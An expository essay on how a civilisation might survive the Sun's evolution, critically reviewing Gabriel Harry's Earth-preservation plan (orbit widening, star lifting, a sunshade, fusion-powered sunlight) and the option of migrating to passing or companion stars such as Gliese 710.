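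Finally, red dwarfs might have fewer habitable planets, by a factor of five if intelligent life arises easily or a hundred if it is rare. Planet counts so far do not show this. Data from the Kepler telescope imply that about 16 per cent of red dwarfs have an Earth-sized planet in the temperate zone, while estimates for Sun-like stars range from about 1 to more than 100 such planets per 100 stars. However, Kepler observed few of the smallest red dwarfs, which are the majority. If those rarely have habitable planets but larger ones often do, some civilisations would begin around red dwarfs of about half the Sun's mass, which stay on the main sequence for more than a hundred billion years.

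## Keeping the Earth habitable by engineering

A civilisation around a star like the Sun would not need a longer-lived star if it could keep its own planet habitable. The argument from stellar evolution assumes that no engineering within the system can repair the loss of the home planet. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, by the independent researcher Gabriel Harry, sets out the most ambitious plan for keeping the Earth habitable, and if the plan could work, that assumption would be false. Harry uses only machines he considers possible under present theory and rejects any measure that would make people leave the Earth. He concludes that the planet could stay habitable for 9.1 quadrillion (9.1 × 10¹⁵) years, about 660,000 times the present age of the universe.

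The plan answers seven threats.

| Threat | When it matters | Harry's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun brightens, then fades | From about 1 billion years | Hide the Sun and replace its light |
| Plate tectonics stops | 1.45 billion years | Heat the Earth's interior with 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year |
| The red giant Sun swallows the Earth | Nearly 8 billion years | Widen the Earth's orbit to 1.2 AU |
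| The day lengthens and the axis may tip | Up to about 50 billion years, when one day would last over a month | Send an artificial sun round the Earth so that it rises every 24 hours |
| The oceans leak into space | About 150 trillion years at today's rate | Bring water from Jupiter |
| Asteroids hit, or Mercury's orbit becomes unstable | At any time, and from about 3.3 billion years | Deflect the asteroids and correct Mercury's orbit |
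| Stars pass close by, or explode nearby | A 1 per cent chance per billion years of a star within 100 AU | Push the Sun aside, or put up a shield of particles |

The figure for the oceans differs from Harry's 1.4 quadrillion years, which is mistaken. At his own rate of 0.3 kilograms a second, the water would last a tenth as long.

The Earth will overheat in about one billion years, and the Sun will leave the main sequence in about five billion. Press coverage has confused these dates with those of other events. Lapointe (2026), in *Earth Has a Billion Years Left*, gives the first as the date of the Sun's expansion and the second as the date it becomes a white dwarf.

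### Moving the Earth

The simplest answer to a brighter Sun is a wider orbit. The energy of a planet's orbit is −GMm/(2r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, m the planet's mass and r its distance from the Sun. For the Earth this comes to −2.65 × 10³³ joules. A move to 1.5 AU therefore needs

2.65 × 10³³ J × (1 − 1/1.5) ≈ 9 × 10³² J,

about as much as the Sun gives off in four weeks.

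Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001), in *Astronomical engineering*, worked out how to supply the energy needed to move the Earth to 1.5 AU. They chose that distance because a planet there would receive as much sunlight as the Earth does today once the Sun is 2.2 times as bright, which they expect in 6.3 billion years. Their method is the gravity assist that space agencies use to speed up probes. It needs a body of about 10¹⁹ kilograms, typical of the large icy objects in the Kuiper Belt, on a long, thin orbit that reaches 650 AU from the Sun and takes almost 6,000 years to complete.

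On its way in, the body passes just ahead of the Earth, 10,000 kilometres from the planet's centre. Its gravity pulls the Earth forwards and the Earth's gravity slows the body, so the Earth gains about 10²⁷ joules of orbital energy. The body then passes Jupiter, which loses orbital energy as it speeds the body up again. Each pass widens the Earth's orbit by about 75 kilometres on average. After about a million passes, the Earth has reached 1.5 AU and Jupiter's orbit has shrunk by 0.03 AU, or half a per cent.

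Jupiter supplies the energy, so the civilisation only has to steer the body. It returns from Jupiter with too much angular momentum, which a change in speed of about 60 metres per second at the far end of its orbit corrects. Korycansky and colleagues allow for about 100 metres per second of further corrections on each trip, which would take about 10²³ joules. Over a million trips, the total is 10²⁹ joules, roughly 1/9,000 of the energy the Earth gains. Fusing the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in one large Kuiper Belt object could supply this.

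The main danger is a collision. The body approaches at about 40 kilometres per second and clears the ground by 3,600 kilometres, a distance it covers in 90 seconds. It has to arrive within 10 to 100 seconds of its schedule. A hit by a body 100 kilometres across would kill everything on Earth down to the level of bacteria. The chance of a collision on each pass would have to stay below one in a hundred million to keep the total risk over a million passes below 1 per cent. A push of 100 metres per second six weeks before the encounter shifts the arrival by almost three hours, so operators could correct errors early.

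Each pass would also raise a tide about ten times as strong as the Moon's. These tides would gradually speed up the Earth's rotation, but passes on the body's outward journey would slow it again, so planners could balance the two effects. Korycansky and colleagues expect the Earth to lose the Moon unless some extra passes, perhaps one in eighty, bring it along. They leave open what would happen to Mars, which already orbits at 1.5 AU.

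Most other ways of pushing the Earth are much worse. Parolari (2026), in *Mover la Tierra para esquivar el final del Sol suena absurdo*, reports estimates by Matteo Ceriotti, a space systems engineer at the University of Glasgow. Chemical rockets would use up 85 per cent of the Earth's mass to move the rest to an orbit like that of Mars, and ion engines would use 13 per cent. A reflecting sail 19 times as wide as the Earth could move the planet there with sunlight in about a billion years. That would leave time to test and repair the sail, which cannot sterilise the planet.

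Harry replaces the single large body with a continuous stream of oxygen from Jupiter. He moves the Earth only to 1.2 AU, which would keep it well away from Mars and, by Schröder and Smith's figures, clear of the red giant. The planets stayed stable on these orbits in his simulation, which covered only 100 million years.

Harry underestimates the stream needed to move the Earth to 1.2 AU. He puts the energy at 3.5 × 10³² joules, which would take the Earth only to 1.15 AU. Reaching 1.2 AU takes 4.4 × 10³² joules, which at his rate of 1.9 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram requires 0.39 Earth masses of oxygen. Jupiter has more than ten times as much. If the beam works half the time for 100 million years, it must carry about 1.5 million tonnes a second, about six times the flow of the Amazon. Harry gives 120,000 tonnes a second, or half the Amazon's flow.

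This weakens his case that the beam is safe. He compares a misaimed beam to a thunderstorm because it would be 1,000 kilometres wide. At the corrected flow, it would deliver almost 40 kilowatts to each square metre of air in its path, nearly thirty times full sunlight. The launcher would be 1.5 million kilometres away, so almost three days' worth of oxygen would already be in flight by the time anyone noticed the error.

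Moving the Earth works only while the Sun is on the main sequence. Moving it out to 52 AU, where it would get as much sunlight at the red giant's peak as it does today, needs only about three times as much energy as moving it to 1.5 AU. But the last part of the Sun's brightening takes around five million years, and keeping up with it using the same kind of body would require a flyby every three years.

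### Taking mass off the Sun

Star lifting would counter a star's brightening directly by removing some of its mass, because a lighter star burns more slowly and shines less. David Criswell proposed the idea in 1985, and *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) calculates how much mass a civilisation would have to remove to keep the sunlight on its planet constant.

A civilisation could keep the Earth habitable for longer by removing mass from the Sun. If it stores the mass close to the Sun, the Earth's orbit does not change, so the Sun's luminosity has to stay constant. If it throws the mass out of the system, the Earth's orbit widens and the Sun can brighten a little. The first method extends the main sequence by about 10 billion years and the second by about 6 billion. Both start by removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Lifting that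 much takes at least 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output, and around 3 per cent if lasers drive the gas off as a stronger solar wind.

Harry simulated the Sun with a standard stellar evolution program, removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year. He attributes this rate to Scoggins and Kipping, but it is 2.5 times the rate in their 2022 paper. In the simulation, the Sun's main sequence ended 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7 billion. The Earth, however, stayed in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion, because the lighter Sun remained fairly dim long after it had used up the hydrogen at its centre.

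One of Harry's totals is wrong. He states that the process removes 0.13 solar masses, or 1.3 × 10²⁹ kilograms. But

5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year × 5.1 × 10⁹ years = 2.6 × 10²⁹ kg,

which is 0.13 solar masses. The figure in solar masses is right and the one in kilograms is half what it should be.

The two studies disagree about the main sequence because Scoggins and Kipping pieced the Sun's future together from models of stars that had always been lighter. A Sun that loses mass keeps the helium it has already made, and its core gets no fresh hydrogen. Scoggins and Kipping acknowledge that their method ignores this. Harry's extension of 0.4 billion years is therefore the better guide to how long the hydrogen at the centre would last.

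His estimate of 9.2 billion years of habitability is less secure. By the end of the main sequence, his Sun has 88 per cent of its present luminosity and the Earth has drifted to 1.15 AU, where it would get only two-thirds of today's sunlight. The Earth would still be in the conservative habitable zone, but it would freeze without much more carbon dioxide. Lifting mass from the Sun more slowly would suit the planet better. The simulated Sun also brightens slowly even without lifting, taking 1.7 billion years to become 10 per cent brighter, compared with about one billion by Gough's formula.

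Harry doubts that star lifting is practical, mainly because of the machinery. It would need a swarm of mirrors around the Sun to collect energy and focus it on the surface. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, shows what happens to such a swarm without active steering. If the orbits are random and fill a thick shell, the average time before a mirror is hit is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sky that the swarm covers).

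Harry's mirrors would orbit the Sun every 3.7 days at 10 solar radii from its centre and intercept 1 per cent of its light, which gives about two months before they start colliding. Fragments from the first collisions would then destroy more mirrors. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction could grind a complete swarm at 1 AU to dust in a few days.

Careful builders would put a swarm in ordered orbits, but the orbits would not stay ordered without upkeep. According to *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026), a planet like Jupiter can turn the steeply tilted orbits in a swarm at 1 AU into elongated orbits that cross one another within about 150,000 years. Mirrors that float on the pressure of sunlight, which McInnes proposed in 2026, would avoid crossing orbits, though worn reflectors or faulty steering could upset their balance. These problems do not rule out a maintained swarm.

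A bolder version would turn the Sun into a red dwarf. Scoggins and Kipping suggest lifting mass from it ten times as fast, which would take at most a third of the Sun's output. Once the Sun was light enough to mix completely, it could burn nearly all of its hydrogen. If the stored gas were then fed back and the waste removed, it might last around 50 trillion years. At that rate of lifting, the Sun would take some 6.5 billion years to become light enough to mix. The hydrogen in its core would normally run out sooner, so the plan relies on the Sun dimming quickly as it loses mass. The Earth would then have to move to within a few hundredths of an AU of the Sun, or get its light from somewhere else.

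### A shade for a red giant

Harry's main plan is to hide the Sun from the Earth completely and replace its light, without altering the Sun itself. A partial shade would be enough for the rest of the main sequence. Even at the end, when the Sun is 1.84 times as bright as it is now, the shade would need to block only 46 per cent of the sunlight. The giant stages are harder because the Sun will then fill a large part of the sky.

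The natural place for a shade is the first Lagrange point, L1, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, where an object keeps pace with the Earth as both orbit. Sunlight would push a lightweight shade away, so a shade at L1 has to be heavy. To avoid this, István Szapudi proposed cooling the present climate with a thin shade on the Earth's side of L1, tied to a counterweight on the sunward side. The Sun's gravity would pull the counterweight towards the Sun while sunlight pushed the shade towards the Earth.

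Harry enlarges this design to a disc 700,000 kilometres wide, half a million kilometres from the Earth. At a tenth of a millimetre thick, it would weigh about 10¹⁷ kilograms, little more than a millionth of the Moon's mass. The tether, some two million kilometres long, would weigh 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. That is less than 1 per cent of the mass of Ceres, but Harry expects that getting enough carbon would mean mining 40 per cent of Ceres. In 2026 he changed the shade's material from aluminium, which Lapointe's article still mentions, to aluminium oxide fabric.

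The disc looks slightly too small. It covers 70 degrees of sky, and Harry puts the width of the red giant Sun at 54 to 60 degrees. But seen from his wider orbit for the Earth, the unlifted Sun in his simulation would span about 71 degrees, and Schröder and Smith's larger giant about 83. Even a thin uncovered rim would be dangerous, because the whole Sun would give the Earth over 1,100 times today's sunlight. A disc about a third wider would cover either one.

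The tether is a greater difficulty. Harry relies on carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms with a theoretical strength of 250 gigapascals at 77 kelvin. But his tether runs from the shade towards the Sun, so the red giant's light would heat it to well over 1,000 kelvin. It would need a cooled or reflecting sheath along its entire length. The design would also need an electromagnet to deflect the solar wind, which would otherwise push on the shade about twenty times as hard as the light does.

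Harry expects that the biosphere would die within hours if the shade failed near the Sun's peak. He proposes keeping a spare on the Moon, along with a smaller emergency shade that would hover 2,000 kilometres above the Earth for a month while crews installed the spare. Hovering would use 3,400 tonnes of antimatter. The facilities that heat the Earth's interior would take about 400 years to make that much, so two emergencies close together would need a much larger store.

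### Sunlight from Jupiter

A complete shade would leave the Earth dark, without the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight it now receives, or 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Harry proposes to replace this energy by fusion. Reactors floating 6,500 kilometres deep in Jupiter's atmosphere would turn helium and hydrogen into nitrogen and send the power up as microwaves. Stations above the planet would convert the microwaves into light of the Sun's natural colours, without the most harmful ultraviolet, and beam it to the Earth via relay mirrors. An artificial sun about 10 kilometres across, orbiting the Earth, could spread the light to preserve the present cycle of days and seasons.

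The reaction turns about 0.15 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy, which gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. The four giant planets contain 3.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of suitable fuel by Harry's count, or 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. Then

4.9 × 10⁴⁰ J / (5.4 × 10²⁴ J a year) = 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years.

The division is correct, but the famous figure also depends on every joule reaching the Earth. If nine-tenths of the energy were lost on the way, the fuel would last 0.9 quadrillion years.

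Harry underestimates the fuel the reactors would need. Supplying 173,000 terawatts at his own energy yield takes about 1,300 kilograms a second, but he puts the figure at 300. He estimates that lasers and magnetic fields could collect 300 kilograms a second from the thin gas between the stars, extending the Earth's life further, to 14.8 nonillion (1.48 × 10³¹) years. That gas would meet less than a quarter of the demand.

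The reaction rate is a more serious problem. Helium fusion needs three nuclei to come together almost at once, so the power per kilogram rises with the square of the density. At the 100 million kelvin and 4 gigapascals that Harry gives, helium would be about 1/200 as dense as air at sea level. The core of a helium-burning star is more than a billion times denser than that, so fusion would run about a billion billion times more slowly in the reactor. Harry does not describe a way to overcome this difference.

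Deuterium might make the idea workable, because it fuses far more easily than helium. Only about one in 40,000 of Jupiter's hydrogen nuclei is deuterium, but that amounts to about 6 × 10²² kilograms, enough for roughly four trillion years of artificial sunlight if the reactors burned it completely. This is less than a two-thousandth of Harry's figure but still hundreds of times longer than the Sun's whole life as a fusing star.

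Jupiter also has to stay in its orbit. Harry's list of threats omits the kicks that may make the giant planets' orbits unstable as the Sun dies. Engineers who can move the Earth might also be able to correct the giant planets' orbits, but Jupiter is 318 times as massive as the Earth.

### Passing stars and supernovae

A star that came within 100 AU could disrupt the orbit of the Earth or Jupiter. Harry proposes moving the Sun, whose gravity would carry the planets with it. Several authors have designed stellar engines, machines that push a star by reflecting its light to one side or expelling some of its gas. According to Harry, their designs would accelerate the Sun by between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared. Even the lowest acceleration would move it 100 AU in about 170,000 years.

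A white dwarf gives too little light for most of these designs, so Harry adds one that doesn't need sunlight. Machines would fire hydrogen from Jupiter past one of the Sun's poles, and the gas would pull the Sun along as it swung by. Moving the Sun 100 AU over a million years would take about five Earth masses of hydrogen, or 2 per cent of the planet's hydrogen.

At a 1 per cent chance per billion years, the Sun would meet such a star about once every 100 billion years. Jupiter's hydrogen would therefore run out after 50 encounters, or about five trillion years, well short of the plan's 9.1 quadrillion. Earlier warning would make the hydrogen last longer, because a push that starts with ten times the lead time needs only a tenth of the gas.

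To shield the Earth from supernovae and other explosions, Harry adopts a proposal by Milan Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić to place a cloud of small objects or particles, held together by an electromagnetic field, between the Earth and the explosion. Astronomers could in principle see the danger long in advance, since the stars that explode are already old or massive.

### Is staying cheaper than leaving?

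Harry argues that the safeguards require a lower rate of energy production than migration does. His estimate for migration is the energy needed to accelerate ten billion people, with a million kilograms of ship each, to a tenth of the speed of light and then stop them. The table compares this with the options for staying.

| Undertaking | Energy (joules) | Source of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10 billion people to another star | 10³¹ | The civilisation's own power plants |
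| Move the Earth to 1.5 AU | 9 × 10³² | Jupiter's orbit, plus about 10²⁹ for steering |
| Light the Earth artificially for 10 billion years | 5.4 × 10³⁴ | Fuel from the giant planets |
| Lift 2 × 10¹⁹ kg a year from the Sun for 10 billion years | 4 × 10⁴⁰ | Sunlight |

Over ten billion years, artificial sunlight takes 5,400 times as much energy as migration, and its cumulative energy use exceeds migration's in less than two million years. Harry acknowledges this, but his point is that migration needs far more power. If the ships accelerate at 1 g, each burn lasts 36 days, and the fleet needs about ten million times the power of the artificial sun.

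That holds only if everyone leaves in the same month. If the civilisation instead sends 10,000 people at a time, one ship every two years, its average power use matches that of the artificial sun, and the whole population has left after about two million years. A civilisation with a billion years of warning has ample time for this.

Slower ships would need much less energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. At 47 kilometres per second, the same fleet would take 27,000 years to reach the nearest star and would need about 2 × 10²⁵ joules to start and stop, as much as four years of artificial sunlight. The difficulty would be keeping the passengers alive for that long. All these energy figures are minimums, since they leave out the energy that real engines waste.

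In this comparison, Harry also assumes that migrants choose a star like the Sun and move again after ten billion years. If they chose a red dwarf, one journey could be enough for a trillion years or more, and artificial sunlight over that time would take about 500,000 times as much energy as the journey.

Leaving therefore takes less energy than the artificial sun, but staying preserves the whole living world as well as the people. Korycansky and colleagues argued that moving the Earth could preserve the entire biosphere. It would take about 10²⁹ joules of the civilisation's own energy, less than Harry's figure for transporting the people alone. Scoggins and Kipping expect that, if anyone leaves, it will be a small part of the population, and that the majority would benefit from a longer-lived star.

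### Upkeep and the single home

Harry makes the very strong assumption that engineers can maintain all of these machines for as long as the Earth needs them, and lists it among the study's limits. If a fatal failure has a constant chance p in any year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−pT). For even odds of lasting 9.1 quadrillion years, p must stay below about 8 in 10¹⁷. For even odds of lasting the four billion years that Harry allots to the shade, which is about 400,000 times as long as people have farmed, p must stay below about one in six billion.

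Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, because a civilisation learns from small failures and would have billions of years to test the shade before needing it. Harry relies on this learning and testing, and on spares. Spares protect against broken parts but do little against a war, a mistake built into every copy, or a society that gradually loses the skills to run the system. Harry recognises the risk of sabotage but hopes that people would be deterred, as they are from nuclear war, because anyone who destroyed the shade would die too. That would not stop an attacker who was willing to die or who lived elsewhere in the Solar System.

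A second home would reduce the danger more than better machinery could. Suppose that each of two homes has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any year, that the failures are independent, and that the survivors need 10,000 years to rebuild the lost home. The chance of losing both is then about one in 50 million a year, fifty times lower than with one home. The second home could also orbit the Sun. Harry concedes that space habitats have this advantage, because their people live in many separate places, and estimates that the asteroid belt has enough carbon for habitats with 50 times the Earth's land area. The habitats would still be exposed to anything that affected the whole planetary system.

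He still ranks the safeguards as the easiest option, with habitats ten times as difficult and migration a hundred times as difficult. He reasons that uncrewed machines are simpler than crewed ones, and that travel between planets is simpler than travel between stars. Both are true for machines of similar size, but they do not show that a shade 700,000 kilometres wide is simpler than a habitat for 10,000 people.

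### Colonies as enemies

Harry argues against founding a second home around another star. Messages between the two worlds would take years, the settlers would have no obligations to the old world, and over generations their beliefs and technology would diverge. After a few million years their descendants might return with better weapons and take the Earth, which they would want because planets like it are rare. The danger grows with each new colony. Harry considers astronomical disasters the smaller risk because they are predictable. He concludes that a civilisation should move as a whole or not at all.

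This is a reasonable worry, but it compares the risk from colonies only with the risk of astronomical disasters. A colony also insures against wars, plagues and engineering failures at home, which nobody can predict millions of years ahead. The motive for an attack is also doubtful, because conquerors could hardly seize the Earth intact. By the time Harry's design was fully in use, the planet would depend on an artificial sun and a tether two million kilometres long. That would, however, make it unusually easy to destroy for an enemy that wanted only to do so.

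Staying at home gives no protection from civilisations that began elsewhere. The same reasoning counts against habitats in the outer Solar System, since their inhabitants could diverge from people on Earth over millions of years, and would be a few hours away by radio and a few years by ship.

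## Moving to a passing star

Stars drift past one another as they orbit the centre of the galaxy, and occasionally one passes much closer to the Sun than Proxima Centauri, which is now four light years away. Hansen and Zuckerman, who look for the least interstellar travel that survival requires, suggest that a civilisation with hundreds of millions of years to spare should wait for such a passage and make the shortest crossing it can.

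### How close other stars come

Imagine a disc of radius R centred on the Sun and facing the oncoming stars. As the stars stream past, the disc sweeps out a cylinder whose length is their speed multiplied by the time, and every star in that cylinder comes within R of the Sun. The rate of passages is therefore

rate = n × V × πR²,

where n is the number of stars per cubic parsec and V is their typical speed. The Sun's gravity hardly bends the paths of stars moving this fast, so the formula can ignore it.

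Hansen and Zuckerman use 0.1 stars per cubic parsec, a rounded average of two estimates, 0.113 from the mass density of nearby stars and 0.076 from a census of star systems within 10 parsecs. For the speed they use 48 kilometres per second, or about 49 parsecs per million years. Then

rate = 0.1 × 49 × 3.14 × R² ≈ 15.4 × R² per million years,

with R in parsecs. About fifteen stars should pass within 1 parsec of the Sun every million years.

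In a billion years, the expected number of stars passing within R parsecs of the Sun is 15,400 × R², which equals one when R is 0.0081 parsecs, or 1,660 AU. If passages happen at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number, and this chance reaches one half at 1,380 AU. Hansen and Zuckerman expect the closest passage in a billion years, roughly the time the Earth has left on the traditional estimate, to be at about 1,500 AU. Passages within 2,000 AU should happen about once every 700 million years.

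| Distance (AU) | Passages expected in 1 billion years | Chance of at least one | Crossing time at 40 km/s (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 9% | 60 |
| 1,500 | 0.8 | 56% | 180 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 77% | 240 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 99.99% | 590 |
| 10,000 | 36 | Practically certain | 1,190 |

Hansen and Zuckerman put the chance of a star passing within 5,000 AU in the next billion years at 81 per cent, which does not fit their own formula. Their rate predicts nine such passages, and the chance of none is then about one in 8,600, so the true figure is well over 99 per cent, which strengthens their case. An 81 per cent chance corresponds to a distance of about 2,100 AU.

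Other counts of stellar passages support the rate to within a factor of two. Fernandez-Puig, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood*, used Gaia satellite data to trace the paths of thousands of stars near the Sun and found 10.6 ± 4.5 passages within 1 parsec per star per million years. Raymond, Kaib and Hopkins (2026), in *Capture of interstellar objects during stellar encounters*, simulated the Sun's history and got 20 per million years. The disagreement matters little here because the closest distance varies only with the inverse square root of the rate. At 10.6 passages per million years, there are even odds that a star will pass within 1,670 AU in a billion years. At 20, that distance is 1,210 AU.

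Hansen and Zuckerman estimate that 81 per cent of main-sequence stars have less than half the Sun's mass, so the star that comes closest will probably be a red dwarf, which a civilisation may not want. A civilisation that insisted on a heavier star would have to accept a distance of about 3,200 AU for the same even odds. Astronomers can forecast passages millions of years ahead, but the good ones are hundreds of millions of years apart. A civilisation would therefore have to decide whether to take a star passing at 3,000 AU or wait without knowing whether a closer one would come.

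### Catching a moving star

At 40 kilometres per second, a ship would cover 1,500 AU in about 180 years but take about 32,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri at its present distance. Hansen and Zuckerman base this speed on the Voyager probes, which left the planets behind at roughly 20 kilometres per second after gravity assists. Because Jupiter's escape speed is about 61 kilometres per second, they infer that future craft could probably double Voyager's speed. They conclude that migration would need no significant advance in technology.

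This is nearly right for the departure. A Jupiter flyby alone would probably fall short, because Jupiter moves at only 13 kilometres per second. But a ship that fired its engines while passing just above Jupiter's cloud tops could leave the Solar System at 40 kilometres per second with a burn that added roughly 10 kilometres per second to its speed.

Arriving is much harder, and the paper says little about it. Hansen and Zuckerman assume that the passing star moves at about 50 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, and Fernandez-Puig and colleagues find that the median passage is faster still, at 61. A ship that flew straight to the point of closest approach at 40 kilometres per second would meet a star crossing its path at right angles at 50. Their relative speed would be

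√(40² + 50²) ≈ 64 km/s,

and without a way to lose that speed the ship would fly past and never return.

The crew could make the stop easier by aiming further along the star's track, so that the ship travelled partly in the same direction as the star, but the voyage would take longer. For a star that passes at 1,500 AU and a ship that leaves at 40 kilometres per second, the trade-off is as follows.

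| Length of voyage (years) | Speed to lose on arrival (km/s) |
|---|---|
| 180 | 64 |
| 300 | 30 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 13 |

On the 500-year voyage, the ship leaves about 125 years before the star is closest and catches it about 375 years after.

Ion engines, which space probes already use, could manage that. With exhaust at 30 kilometres per second, a ship would need 0.9 tonnes of propellant for every tonne it delivered. To slow a 100,000-tonne ship over fifty years, the engines would need about 25 megawatts in the exhaust alone. A small power station can produce that much, but the ship's would have to run on nuclear fuel, far from any sunlight, after more than four centuries in space.

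The ship would then be drifting in the outskirts of the new system, and getting into a warm orbit takes a larger change in speed. Suppose the star has 0.3 solar masses, with its habitable zone near 0.1 AU. A ship that fell straight in to that distance would arrive at 75 kilometres per second, even if it had done no braking on the way. It would have to slow by about 24 kilometres per second to stay in a circular orbit there. Ion engines are too weak to do this in one pass, and a chemical rocket would burn about 200 tonnes of propellant for each tonne it delivered. A much smaller burn, of about 2.5 kilometres per second, would keep the ship from escaping. If the star had suitable planets, the ship could then use their gravity to shrink its orbit over many years.

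When the distance is a hundred times shorter, a ship can travel a hundred times more slowly and arrive in the same time. It can then carry 10,000 times the mass for the same energy, as Hansen and Zuckerman point out. Waiting for a close star therefore makes energy a minor problem, but the problems of stopping and of keeping people alive remain.

### A society in transit

Even on the fastest voyage in the table, everyone who set out would die before arrival. *HERITAGE* (2017), which presents a computer program for simulating crews on such voyages, considers possible solutions. Suspended animation does not exist. A ship carrying embryos could be smaller, but the paper still leans towards a generation ship, in which people live, have children and die on the way.

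*Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) used the same program to find the minimum crew for a far longer trip, a 6,300-year voyage to a planet of Proxima Centauri at about 200 kilometres per second. With 34 couples at the start, 94 to 98 per cent of the simulated crews arrived genetically healthy. With 49 couples, or 98 people, essentially all did. These results hold only if the number of births is set every year according to how crowded the ship is, and unions between close relatives are forbidden. Without rules that adapt in this way, the simulated crews died out.

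A voyage of a few centuries has far fewer generations in which inbreeding could build up, so genetics should be less of a constraint. But the simulation tests only whether a population can reproduce, and a society also needs enough people to repair a reactor, teach medicine and replace the experts who die young. *World ships* (2020) sorts designs by speed and population. Below 1 per cent of the speed of light, it has "colony ships", with up to 100,000 people, and "world ships", with more, but no class for crews under 1,000. The migrants' ship is in this slow group because it travels at 40 kilometres per second, or 0.013 per cent of the speed of light.

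Feeding a crew looks easier over a short distance. *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships* (2019) finds that stored food for an interstellar crew would weigh millions of tonnes, so the crew has to grow food on board. On a 180-year crossing, 98 people eating two kilograms a day would need about 13,000 tonnes. A large ship could carry that, but nobody knows how to keep food edible for 180 years, and a crew of 10,000 would need more than a million tonnes.

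Gertz objects that a starship's ecosystem could collapse or its passengers could lose their skills. Both objections still apply to a voyage to a passing star, though it would take centuries rather than tens of thousands of years. No one has built a sealed ecosystem that supports people for even a small fraction of a century.

A close passage also leaves little time for migration. The least demanding way to move everyone to another star was to send one ship every two years for two million years, but a star that passes at 1,500 AU is within reach for only a few centuries. Moving ten billion people in 300 years would mean launching about 33 million a year. Hansen and Zuckerman require only that enough people move to ensure that the civilisation continues, so most of the population would stay behind.

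The migrants' new star would probably be a red dwarf, whose planets may have no air, so they should expect to go on living in habitats. But a society that can live in sealed habitats for centuries could also do so in the outer Solar System, using a shade when the Sun becomes a red giant, without making the voyage. The advantage of moving is that a red dwarf will still be shining long after the Sun has become a white dwarf and faded.

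### Gliese 710

Gliese 710, an orange dwarf with 0.6 of the Sun's mass, is now 19 parsecs away and heading almost straight for the Solar System. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues calculate that it will pass 12,809 ± 470 AU from the Sun in 1.34 million years.

The forecast has improved greatly with better data. The Hipparcos satellite, Gaia's predecessor, gave a median distance of 0.267 parsecs, or 55,000 AU, according to *Stars that approach within one parsec of the Sun* (2022). Gaia's second data release reduced it to 0.068 parsecs and its third to 0.064. *Search for Close Stellar Encounters with the Solar System* (Bobylev and Bajkova, 2022) gives 0.052 parsecs, or about 10,700 AU, also from the third release. The latest figure, 0.062 parsecs, uses the same release with a better measurement of how fast the star is approaching. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues then corrected that speed for the stretching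 of the star's light by its own gravity and for the motion of gas at its surface. This lowered the speed from 14.4 to 13.9 kilometres per second and made the passage some 50,000 years later. The correction seems to have the wrong sign, because stretched light makes an approaching star look slower than it is. Reversing it would give about 15 kilometres per second and a passage in about 1.25 million years.

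Gliese 710 will pass eight times further out than the star in the passage Hansen and Zuckerman consider, but it will be unusually easy to catch because it will pass at only 13.9 kilometres per second, slower than more than 99 per cent of the passages that Fernandez-Puig and colleagues found. A ship could leave when the star was closest, keep pace with it along its track and drift across the gap in 4,000 years. It would have to leave at only about 21 kilometres per second, not much faster than Voyager, and slow down by about 15 kilometres per second on arrival. A direct trip at 40 kilometres per second would take 1,500 years, but the ship would have to slow down by 42 kilometres per second.

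The star would make a good refuge. It gives off 9 per cent of the Sun's light, and dividing its fuel by its luminosity gives an estimated main-sequence lifetime of about 64 billion years. A planet 0.3 AU from it would receive about as much light as the Earth does from the Sun. But the star will arrive at least several hundred million years before the Earth's surface is in serious trouble, so a civilisation that moved then would be doing so as a precaution.

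Estimates differ on how rare such a chance is. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues estimate that a given star has a passage this close about once in 48 million years. Their own rate within 1 parsec, scaled down by the square of the distance, gives one in about 25 million years, and Hansen and Zuckerman's gives one in 17 million. The Sun may have had another such passage recently. Raymond and colleagues report that HD 7977, a Sun-like star, passed about 2.8 million years ago, at a distance that comet orbits suggest was between 6,000 and 10,000 AU.

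Close passages can also do harm. Gliese 710 will take about 70,000 years to pass through the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, and will disturb the cloud's inner part. Some astronomers expect such passages to send showers of comets towards the planets, though Fernandez-Puig and colleagues note that no clear link with impacts on the Earth has yet emerged. Only much closer stars threaten the planets' orbits. In 21 of Raymond and colleagues' 1,000 simulated histories of the Sun, a star came within 100 AU, which could destabilise those orbits.

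### A second star that is already there

Many civilisations could move to a companion of their own star instead of waiting for another star to pass. According to Hansen and Zuckerman, 44 per cent of stars between 0.7 and 1.3 solar masses belong to systems of two or more stars. The companion is most often a longer-lived red dwarf.

Moving to a companion star avoids most of the difficulties of moving to a passing one. Two stars 1,000 AU apart orbit each other at about 1 kilometre per second, so a ship has to lose almost no speed beyond its own cruising speed when it arrives. At 40 kilometres per second the crossing takes about 120 years. Because the companion stays nearby, migrants can leave at any time, send supplies after the first ships, and keep travelling between the stars for millions of years.

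The 44 per cent figure overstates how many civilisations have this option. About 80 per cent of these pairs are less than 1,000 AU apart, and surveys suggest that planets form less readily, or survive less often, in such pairs. Hansen and Zuckerman therefore count only the wider 20 per cent of pairs as likely birthplaces of civilisations. That leaves 9 per cent of Sun-like stars with both a good chance of planets and a refuge, or about one in seven of the stars they consider possible homes.

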